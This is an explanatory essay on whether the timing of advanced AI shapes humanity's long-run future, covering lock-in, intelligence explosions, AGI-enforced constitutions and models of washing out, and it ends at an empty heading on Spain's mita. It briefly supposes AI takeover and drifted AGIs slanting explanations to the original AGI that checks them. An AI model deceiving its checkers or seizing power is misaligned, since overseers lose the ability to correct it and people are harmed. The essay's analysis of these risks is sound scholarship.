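# Does humanity's long-run future depend on when advanced AI arrives?

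## The question and the ideas it rests on

Advanced AI is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect its arrival to be a turning point. They think humanity's long-run future could go many different ways until then, but that the range may be much narrower afterwards and may stay narrow for as long as civilisation lasts. This idea fits well with longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to lasting effects on the far future.

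Whether the arrival of advanced AI settles the future is easily confused with whether an earlier or later arrival would change what gets settled. A coin toss can decide who wins a match even though the time of the toss makes no difference.

The argument has four steps:

1. The long-run outcome is still open. Very different futures remain likely.
2. Advanced AI could settle much of it. Whoever controls such systems, or the systems themselves, could hold the world to one set of values or institutions for a very long time.
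3. The arrival may be abrupt. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again, and progress becomes rapid and feeds on itself.
4. So what people do beforehand has unusually lasting effects. This applies above all to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) list several views of the far future under which this argument could fail. If humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, if competition will push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or if moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal, then the outcome is not really open today. If nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years, then nothing ever settles the outcome. They themselves think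 that some of the most important features of the future are undetermined now and could become determined "relatively soon", meaning soon compared with the trillions of years that life might last.

They mostly defend a claim about feasibility. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. They don't claim that people would choose to. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, expressed more doubt about his own case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of its weakest parts and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

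Abruptness plays a different part in the argument from the other claims. A slow arrival could settle the future just as firmly as a fast one, but people could find and correct mistakes along the way, so there would be less reason to do the alignment work in advance.

### From Good to Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The best-known early source is a passage by Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last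 invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition contains the whole problem of alignment, but people sometimes leave it out when they quote Good. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the paragraph but stops just before the condition. Good took it seriously. He suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes (at least 100,000 million pounds, on an estimate he borrowed), and then said it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on the *early* construction of such a machine, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the reasoning about machines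 designing machines doesn't depend on it.

Parts of the idea are older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early sources, records that Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, an early form of the argument's fourth step, that safety work should come first.

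Other writers, including novelists, kept developing the idea through the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge (1993) brought Good's passage, including its docility clause, to a new audience. He complained that Good had not followed his own thought to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

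The philosopher Nick Bostrom assembled nearly the whole argument in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Bostrom wrote that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might have no rival, and it would have no reason to change its top goal, since any change would be a loss as judged by that goal. A great deal would therefore depend on the goal its designers gave it at the start. "Our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems," Bostrom wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was working on the same problem under the name "Friendly AI" and wrote a chapter on AI for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He later cited that chapter for the point that whether great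 power in an AI would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. The institute he worked with aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.

Bostrom ended his paper by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason, discussed below, concerns the order in which technologies arrive. So believing that advanced AI will be decisively important is not, by itself, a reason to prefer that it arrive late rather than early.

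### Measuring the future

To say that an event changes the long-run future, one needs some way of describing that future. A trajectory is the course of civilisation's value over time. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom EA Forum's *Trajectory change* quotes, thought of it in 2013 as a collection of graphs, one for wealth, one for happiness, one for the state of science and so on. A simpler version comes from Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*. He draws a single curve whose height v(t) is the value of humanity at time t. The value of the whole future is then the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time τ:

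V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ, which equals v̄ × τ

where v̄ is the average height. If v₀ is the height today, then the whole future is worth (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100) times as much as the present century. Ord notes that a typical species in our position could look forward to about 10,000 more centuries. Even if the average one were no better than ours, the future would be worth 10,000 times the present century, and if it were ten times better the figure would be 100,000.

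The value of changing the trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one. Suppose an action raises the curve by one per cent through all 10,000 centuries, each as good as ours. The action is worth as much as 100 centuries like this one. If the same gain fades after a single century, it is worth one hundredth of a century. People say an action washes out when its effects dwindle until they make no predictable difference to the far future. Most actions presumably wash out, and sceptics think practically all of them do.

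Ord says the framework applies only if value can be at least roughly added up and each piece of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out some theories, such as one that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. He also gives later value the same weight as earlier value, and leaves aside moral rules unrelated to value.

The standard exception to washing out is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value. Ord points out that such a catastrophe could happen in our time, that humanity could not recover from it, and that people acting together could prevent it. So the expected value of preventing one grows with the size of the future.

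William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that some people who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future have no such reason to prevent an AI takeover. These people think preventing extinction is the only predictable way to help the far future, because we can predict only whether there will be a civilisation, and not how good it will be. But if AI systems took over and killed everyone, they would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Caring about alignment for the sake of the far future therefore requires believing that some civilisations would be predictably better than others. Someone who believes this about humans and machines will find it hard to say why it could never be true of two human political orders. This seems right, and it means that the usual case for alignment already relies on a stronger assumption than the case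 for preventing extinction does.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent if its final state depends on events along the way that could have gone otherwise. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds three conditions to answer the worry about washing out. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and it must change what we should expect the future to be worth. The third condition excludes effects whose value nobody could have predicted. A chance meeting in 1750 may have permanently altered who is alive today, but nobody in 1750 had any reason to arrange or prevent it.

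Lock-in is a strong case of path dependence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Extinction counts, and a wave of space settlement in many directions would also count if it made any common government permanently impossible, even if nobody intended that result. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random.

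They chose this wording over a more obvious definition, on which a thing is locked in when it is almost impossible to change. The obvious definition depends on who has the power to make the change. If a ruler could repeal a law at any time but never will, the law will stay, yet that definition doesn't count it as locked in. It therefore misses the cases that matter most. A drawback of the probabilistic definition is that it makes lock-in a matter of degree, since "notable" and "far fewer" have no precise thresholds. It also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains willing to think again.

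The word also doesn't imply that the result is bad. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent. Alignment can likewise have good or bad results, because an AI that faithfully does what its makers want can preserve either decent institutions or a tyranny. Bostrom had already listed a superintelligence built to serve only its makers as one of the dangers. The effects of alignment work will therefore depend partly on whose goals the systems end up with.

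### An urn with two balls

The Pólya urn, a model from probability theory named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how an open outcome can settle. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, and the chance of red on the next draw rises to two thirds. Each time a color is drawn, it becomes more likely to be drawn again. In the long run the share of red balls settles at a fixed number, but at the outset that number is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

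Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how open the outcome is. At the start, the variance of the long-run share is 1/12. The first draw, whichever colour comes up, cuts it by a third, to 1/18. After n draws of which r were red, the long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. The n + 1 possible values of r are equally likely, and the variance averaged over them is 1/(6(n + 2)), which is 2/(n + 2) of its starting value.

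| Draws so far | Average share of the original variance still left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 18 | 10% |
| 98 | 2% |

The hundredth draw removes only about one part in 5,000. Interfering with the urn also has less effect later on. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected long-run share of red from 50 to 67 per cent, while adding it when the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour raises the share from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. In both cases the effect is permanent.

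In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The first draw from the urn happens to reduce variance by the same fraction. His figure is a personal judgement and the urn's is arithmetic, so neither supports the other, but the comparison illustrates the scale of the change he has in mind. A third would be an enormous amount for one century to settle, though most of the variance would remain.

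The argument about AI involves deliberate choice and abrupt change, and the urn has neither. Nobody chooses the draws, and the outcome becomes fixed gradually, one ball at a time. Letting someone add a thousand balls at once would introduce both. If the new balls have the same mix of colours as the old ones, the share of red will stay close to its current value. If they are all blue, that person's choice determines the outcome, and the earlier draws hardly matter.

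### Mattering for ever, and mattering until AI arrives

The urn's future also depends only on how many balls of each colour it holds now, not on the order in which they were added. Drawing red, red, blue leaves three reds and two blues, and so does drawing blue, red, red, so the two urns have the same prospects from then on. Early draws therefore affect the long run only through their effect on the urn's current contents.

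The claim that events before advanced AI matter forever could mean that some of them have permanent effects whatever happens later, as extinction would. It could also mean that early events shape the world into which advanced AI arrives, and that its arrival then makes some features of that world permanent. On this second reading, an event's effects only have to last until advanced AI arrives.

MacAskill suggests that the American Founders might turn out to have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived, in modified but recognisable form, for about 250 years. If the United States then wins a race to superintelligence, and the new world order rests on AI-enforced institutions built on liberal ideas, the Founders' values would shape the far future too. But 250 years is a tiny fraction of the future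 Ord considers, and without that later event the Constitution's influence might fade like that of everything else.

The two readings call for different evidence. If early events have permanent effects by themselves, historians should be able to find old causes whose influence shows no sign of fading. If early events matter only through the state of the world when AI arrives, then an influence that fades over several centuries could still matter, provided AI arrives before it is gone. The date is therefore important, because the effects of something done today have less time to fade if advanced AI is ten years away than if it is two hundred years away. On this second reading, an alignment method also matters only if people still know it and use it when they build advanced AI.

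### Three senses of timing

People who argue about the timing of AI may mean the calendar date. Good's bet on the twentieth century was about a date, and so was the claim in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the twenty-first century.

They may mean the order in which things happen, which was the basis for Bostrom's recommendation of haste. He regarded advanced nanotechnology as a serious threat to survival. If it arrived before superintelligence, humanity would have to survive the dangers of nanotechnology and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help deal with nanotechnology, and humanity would face one gamble instead of two. This reasoning doesn't depend on the calendar date, and neither does the hope that reliable alignment methods will exist before the systems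 that need them.

Or they may mean the speed of the transition once it begins. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this online in late 2008, disagreeing about how quickly AI systems could improve their own capabilities. In his later paper, Yudkowsky laid out three cases. In a "fizzle", extra intelligence brings so little return that life goes on mostly as before. In a "combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it takes between a month and a year to double, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", a single system improves itself so fast that people may have no chance to react. He insists that this last case is a different thesis from a general economic speed-up, even a dramatic one.

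Date, order and speed can change independently. A ten-year halt to all research worldwide would delay advanced AI without changing the order of discoveries. If the halt covered only the training of more capable AI while alignment research continued, it would change the order too. If companies stockpiled computer chips during those ten years, the transition might come later but go faster. Whether a delay would make the future better or worse may therefore depend on what else it changes.

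## Arguments that advanced AI could fix the long-run future

Rulers have often tried to make their laws or religion permanent, and nearly all have eventually failed. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the usual reasons: rulers die, they can't decide what the next generation will believe, and they can't build an institution that will reliably pursue their aims after they are gone. Inventions, plagues, blunders, rebellions and foreign armies also keep upsetting what they set up.

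MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles, which would make the constant change of the past a poor guide to the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but the ball always settles in a single slot. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks past change proves that change will continue forever, but whether history can settle in the same way depends on the mechanisms he describes.

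### A constitution enforced by AGI

Karnofsky admitted on Cold Takes that he had no in-depth technical report behind his claims about lock-in, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman then worked out one mechanism in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in*. In MacAskill's retelling for Forethought, a single power dominates the world. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, and it wants to keep some constitution for ever. The constitution can be as complicated as it likes. The dominant power then takes four steps:

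1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI could run the country outright. Or engineers could design all military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to refer disputed cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in several places.
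4. As later AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the goals they started with.

Human institutions have never been able to do the last two things. Judges who apply an old constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought of a new case, and each generation guesses differently. MacAskill compares consulting a stored copy of the original AGI to the Supreme Court calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they think.

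A computer file can also stay exactly the same, because an undamaged copy can replace a damaged one. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in any given year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten copies in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Real losses wouldn't be independent, since a war or a software flaw could hit every site at once, and almost all of the danger would come from such shared causes.

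The checking looks less secure than the storage. The original AGI can only judge the case it is given, and after ten thousand years that case might involve technologies and kinds of being it had never encountered. Someone would have to explain these to it, and a later AGI whose goals had drifted could slant the explanation. Keeping old versions from many different periods would help, but exact storage only guarantees that a record of the original goals survives, and whether those goals still guide decisions depends on the checking.

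The scheme also assumes that people have learned how to align an AGI. If they haven't, an AGI with goals that nobody intended could use the same copies and checks to preserve those goals.

MacAskill doesn't think the scheme needs a world government. A single country could set it up at home, and the result could last indefinitely if that country later dominated the world or could keep a stable share of power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a permanent treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. Verification would require a much better ability to read an AI's goals from its weights. Such a treaty might appeal to both sides because it would avoid the losses from war and economic conflict.

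### Other ways to preserve values and power

Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values. AI systems don't age, and MacAskill expects that rapid technological progress after AGI could greatly extend human lives too. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. A ruler who expects to be alive in a thousand years would also have a selfish reason to care who holds power then, even without an ideology to protect.

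Rulers who do die could choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would then not need surveillance or terror, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Values can also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that gives all its children its current morality might stop progressing without anyone intending it.

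People may also become able to rewrite their own convictions. A religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, and a party loyalist might make her loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Under social pressure, more ordinary people might make themselves incapable of holding a view that their neighbours find disgusting. Some of these changes would probably never be undone, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and also to keep wanting to obey. MacAskill worries about this mainly where the people who modify themselves will also hold power for a very long time.

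Lock-in also needs some protection from disruption, because a neighbour could still conquer a ruler whose values are stable. New inventions are one source of disruption. They would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover, and might become rarer well before then as fewer remained to be found. Better forecasting would let leaders avoid many mistakes, and better technology would protect them from floods, droughts and disease.

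Rivals would matter less if one group held most of the world's power. A global dictator might still give up power or reconsider how to use it, so the future might not be completely fixed. MacAskill thinks either change is less likely than under freer institutions, because nobody could force a dictator to answer objections. He also suspects that people who gain such power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic.

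Even in a world with many powers, borders could freeze if defending territory became much easier than taking it, which international relations scholars call defence dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage might be permanent between star systems. If so, the first division of the stars would greatly affect every later one, whether the stars went to whoever arrived first or were auctioned in a way that favoured whoever was richest at the time. He adds that this first division could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, since minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough, by his estimate, to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

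Some of these mechanisms are much more speculative than others. Copying software exactly is routine, but nobody knows how to edit a person's convictions, and whether a star system would be easy to defend depends on weapons that nobody has designed. The argument requires at least one mechanism that keeps values stable and at least one that protects against rivals and accidents. It doesn't require every mechanism to work, because several can substitute for one another. For example, immortal rulers don't need carefully designed heirs.

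### Lock-in escape velocity

The leaders of a new world government may end up ruling forever without ever needing the means to guarantee it, if they can use each period in power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. For example, the leaders might be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They could use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use those 20 to secure a further 40.

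A high chance of keeping power at each stage isn't enough to make rule permanent, though. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. After seven stages, or 1,270 years, they will probably have lost it. After twenty stages, or about ten million years, they have a 12 per cent chance of still being in power, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk per stage to shrink quickly, even as the stages get longer. Still, even a 12 per cent chance of ruling for ten million years would be extraordinary by historical standards.

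If the idea is right, the outcome could become irreversible well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. Because MacAskill expects AGI soon, he thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity.

He thinks people in power would probably try. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect was gone from Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that people in power would try, but mixed evidence that they would succeed. Mary's policy ended soon after she died, and longer lives or designed heirs would remove that obstacle.

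### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill's estimate that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value is a judgement with no model behind it. He supports one part of it with a forecast. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He doesn't calculate how much variance AGI would remove. For that, he relies on his view that an intelligence explosion would probably concentrate power and that those who had power would want to keep it.

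A one-third fall in uncertainty could also describe very different centuries. There could be a one-in-three chance that everything is settled and a two-in-three chance that nothing is, or some event could be certain to happen and remove a third of the uncertainty, as the first draw from the Pólya urn does. The estimate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, though the difference matters for deciding how to prepare.

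MacAskill also argues that extinction is less of a special case than many longtermists suppose, because another civilisation might replace ours. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and if most other mammals survive, he puts the chance that another species eventually builds a technological civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none does, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens will settle this part of the universe. Taking both figures as one half, the chance that nobody replaces us is 25 per cent. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than if this part of the universe would otherwise stay empty for good.

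More generally, if the average replacement is worth a fraction q of our own civilisation, preventing extinction keeps 1 − 0.75q of its original value:

| Worth of a replacement, compared with us | Value of preventing extinction that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Half as good | 62.5% |
| Equally good | 25% |
| A third better | 0% |

So even people who care only about preventing extinction need an opinion on how good other civilisations would be, as do people who want to prevent an AI takeover.

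Very little evidence supports either probability. The philosopher Christian Tarsney writes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that he knows of no research that strongly constrains how often intelligence would evolve again on Earth. He also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. The logic holds without exact numbers, but a reader could reasonably put the reduction at 20 per cent or at 95. Preventing extinction would still be important, because a quarter of an astronomical value is still astronomical. But the argument means that preventing extinction and influencing which values last are more alike than they first appear, and that the choice between them depends on how much people can do about each.

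### Competition and the need for a takeover

Hanson disputed an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks MacAskill mixes up two very different ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its own values, or competition might continue with nobody in charge until the values that compete best had become the most common.

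Hanson finds the takeover implausible, because immortality alone produces neither a conqueror nor stable values. Biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria still compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can live for centuries, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but people constantly rewrite it and it gradually stops working properly. Hanson thinks only the scenario associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* could produce such a takeover. In that scenario, a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, which he has long doubted will happen. Even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

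The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this objection, because it relies on exact copies of the original goals and on machines that enforce them, and no firm or nation has ever had either. But the point about software is sound. A program whose file never changes can still stop working when everything around it changes, and an ancient AGI asked to rule on an unfamiliar world would face a similar problem. The billion-year limit matters less, because it is a thousand times as long as the million or so years that Ord suggests for a typical species in our position.

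Competition is a more serious difficulty. If rivals can always overturn a state that refuses to adapt, exact copies of its constitution won't save it. MacAskill's answers are a hegemon with no rivals, treaties enforced by machines, and defence dominance. Defence dominance would let several powers each keep their own values without any of them taking over the world, which neither of Hanson's two routes covers. It is uncertain whether defenders will have such a large advantage.

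His decentralised route would also settle the future without anyone taking over. Early choices would affect the result if it depends on who gets ahead early, but nobody can influence it if competition selects the same values wherever it starts.

Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy is dangerous. In the book, MacAskill hopes for a "long reflection", perhaps many centuries in which humanity stays safe and debates what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions now to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to limit competition between nations would be strong enough to freeze values itself. Lock-in escape velocity, which MacAskill described three years later, strengthens this worry, because an authority created to keep the future open for 10 years could use those years to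 secure the next 20.

### Which mechanisms need an abrupt transition?

Concentration of power depends on speed more than any of the other mechanisms do. Suppose one AI project is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, which might be enough to dominate the world. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to be faster still, with growth that keeps accelerating, so even a small lead could become decisive. Power could also build up slowly through conquest or economic growth, but then rivals would have time to form alliances, copy the technology or catch up.

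Reaching technological maturity within a lifetime or two also requires very fast progress. In a slow transition, new inventions might keep disrupting the political order for centuries.

AGI-enforced constitutions, longer lives, designed successors and self-modification depend on what the technology can do, not directly on how fast it arrives. A government that acquired reliable AI enforcers after 50 years of gradual progress could preserve its constitution just as well as one that acquired them after two years. But after 50 years, many other governments would probably have them too, so the world might end up with dozens of separate lock-ins. A worldwide lock-in would then require conquest or a treaty. Today's leaders would also probably not live long enough to benefit from life extension. Defenders could still have the advantage between star systems after a slow transition, but a sudden one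 would make it more likely that a single group claimed most of the stars.

Escape velocity is possible in a fast or slow transition, but a slow one makes it harder because the leaders have to stay in power by ordinary political means until the next useful technology appears, which might take decades.

MacAskill writes that the world might go "quite suddenly" from an open future to one whose course seems clear. He expects this because he assumes AGI will set off explosive technological development, bringing all of these possibilities within a few years or decades of one another. If development were slower, they might come one at a time, and people could see the effects of one before dealing with the next.

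### A model of effects that wash out

Tarsney's paper puts into mathematical form the sceptical view that the effects of almost everything disappear over time. He considers an action meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there, and asks how long the difference is likely to last. It lasts until a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether the action succeeded. If the aim is to prevent extinction, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Or, if the action had failed and the civilisation had died out, a new one could have arisen in the same region.

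If such events come at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which falls towards zero as t increases. In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value v every year. If an action raises the probability of the better state by p, its expected value is approximately

p × v / r

as long as r isn't so small that the end of Earth's habitability becomes the limit. Halving the rate of nullifying events doubles the value of the action. If humanity instead settles the stars at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The expected value then depends on the integral of t³e^(−rt), which is 6/r⁴, and a tenfold cut in r can make the action 10,000 times more valuable.

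Tarsney compares two uses of a million dollars. Spent on public health in poor countries, it would save about 333 lives, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it might slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone on Earth did nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise that chance by one percentage point, and that a million dollars buys its proportional share of the work. The resulting increase in the chance of survival is p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He intends this estimate to be very pessimistic, since early efforts should accomplish more than average ones.

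| Nullifying events per year | Average wait | Value of the grant if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

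The values are multiples of what the public-health grant achieves. If humanity settles the stars, the far-future grant achieves more when r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event in about 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is about 0.000000012, or one in roughly 83 million years. Under less pessimistic assumptions, with a p of one in ten billion and a future solar system that holds a hundred times as much value as today's, the threshold for staying on Earth rises to about 0.006.

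Tarsney thinks that attempts to improve institutions or values probably have a higher r than attempts to prevent extinction. A later generation can repeal a good law, or pass it if the current generation fails to. If a reform lasted a thousand years on average, its r would be 0.001, more than seven times the higher threshold. The threshold would be different for a reform with a different p and different stakes, but the comparison gives some idea of how much persistence the lock-in argument requires.

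MacAskill's mechanisms can be read as reasons to expect a much lower r after AGI than before it. An AGI-enforced constitution would be hard to repeal, and if a bad one came first, a good one would be hard to adopt later. Both success and failure would therefore last, as Tarsney's calculation requires. Escape velocity describes an r that falls over time, while Tarsney's basic models hold r constant starting a thousand years from now. He notes that uncertainty about r has a similar effect to a falling r, because a civilisation that has lasted a very long time was probably stable all along.

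The case for lock-in is therefore compatible with the model, which specifies how stable the result would have to be. MacAskill gives reasons for thinking that it could be that stable. But nobody has measured r for an institution run by AGI, and the table shows how quickly the conclusion changes with r.

Tarsney also worries about relying on tiny probabilities. Suppose someone gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as one in a million per year. The grant for the far future would then still be worth at least 47 times as much as the other one. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million combination of assumptions, and the chance that the grant makes any difference is itself minute. If MacAskill is right that lasting lock-in this century is fairly likely, the assumptions become much less improbable,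 but the chance that any one person or grant changes the result could still be very small.

### Is there only one possible course?

A different objection is that people have no real choice about the outcome. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They think people can delay but not forgo a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that AI that can replace human workers entirely is therefore inevitable.

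They point first to inventions that several people made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium. Engineers in Britain and Germany separately built jet engines in the late 1930s. Isolated societies have also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs had developed independently for more than 10,000 years, but like the Spanish they had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional soldiers.

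Attempts to stop useful technologies have also tended to fail. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and his co-authors attribute the limits on nuclear power to the availability of coal and gas, which do the same job. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so its absence for one generation is weak evidence. They chose these examples, and nobody has counted how often such bans succeed. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because they are writing for a company that is building AI to automate whole jobs, and the article ends by inviting readers to apply for work there.

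They may be right about technology, but most of their evidence concerns which inventions appear, while MacAskill is mainly concerned with whose values will govern how inventions are used. In one of their own examples, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly the same telephone on 14 February 1876. Bell's filing was the fifth that day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. The world would have had telephones either way, but Bell got the patent, partly because of the timing. Likewise, the Spanish and the Aztecs had similar kinds of state but worshipped different gods, and which of them won mattered a great deal for Mexico.

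Barnett and colleagues also make the broader claim that certain social structures must emerge at particular stages of development. If the same were true of values, it would undermine the argument for lock-in, because societies would end up with the same values whichever path they took. Their examples don't show this, because hierarchy, taxes and armies are compatible with many different moral and political systems.

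Barnett and his co-authors compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, while MacAskill describes a ball that rolls over hills until it comes to rest in a valley. They disagree about how many valleys, or stable outcomes, there are. The history of invention can't settle this, since it mostly shows how societies came to have the same tools. Cases where chance gave similar societies different institutions are more useful, because they show whether the differences lasted.

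## Historical evidence on lasting effects and chance

In 1573 Spain began forcing more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to each send a seventh of their adult men to work in its silver and mercury mines. Communities outside the boundary of this system, called the mita, sent none. Spain abolished the mita in 1812, but researchers can still compare places on either side of the boundary.

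Comparisons like this can show whether an event's effects lasted, but path dependence also requires that the event could have gone otherwise.

### The mita boundary

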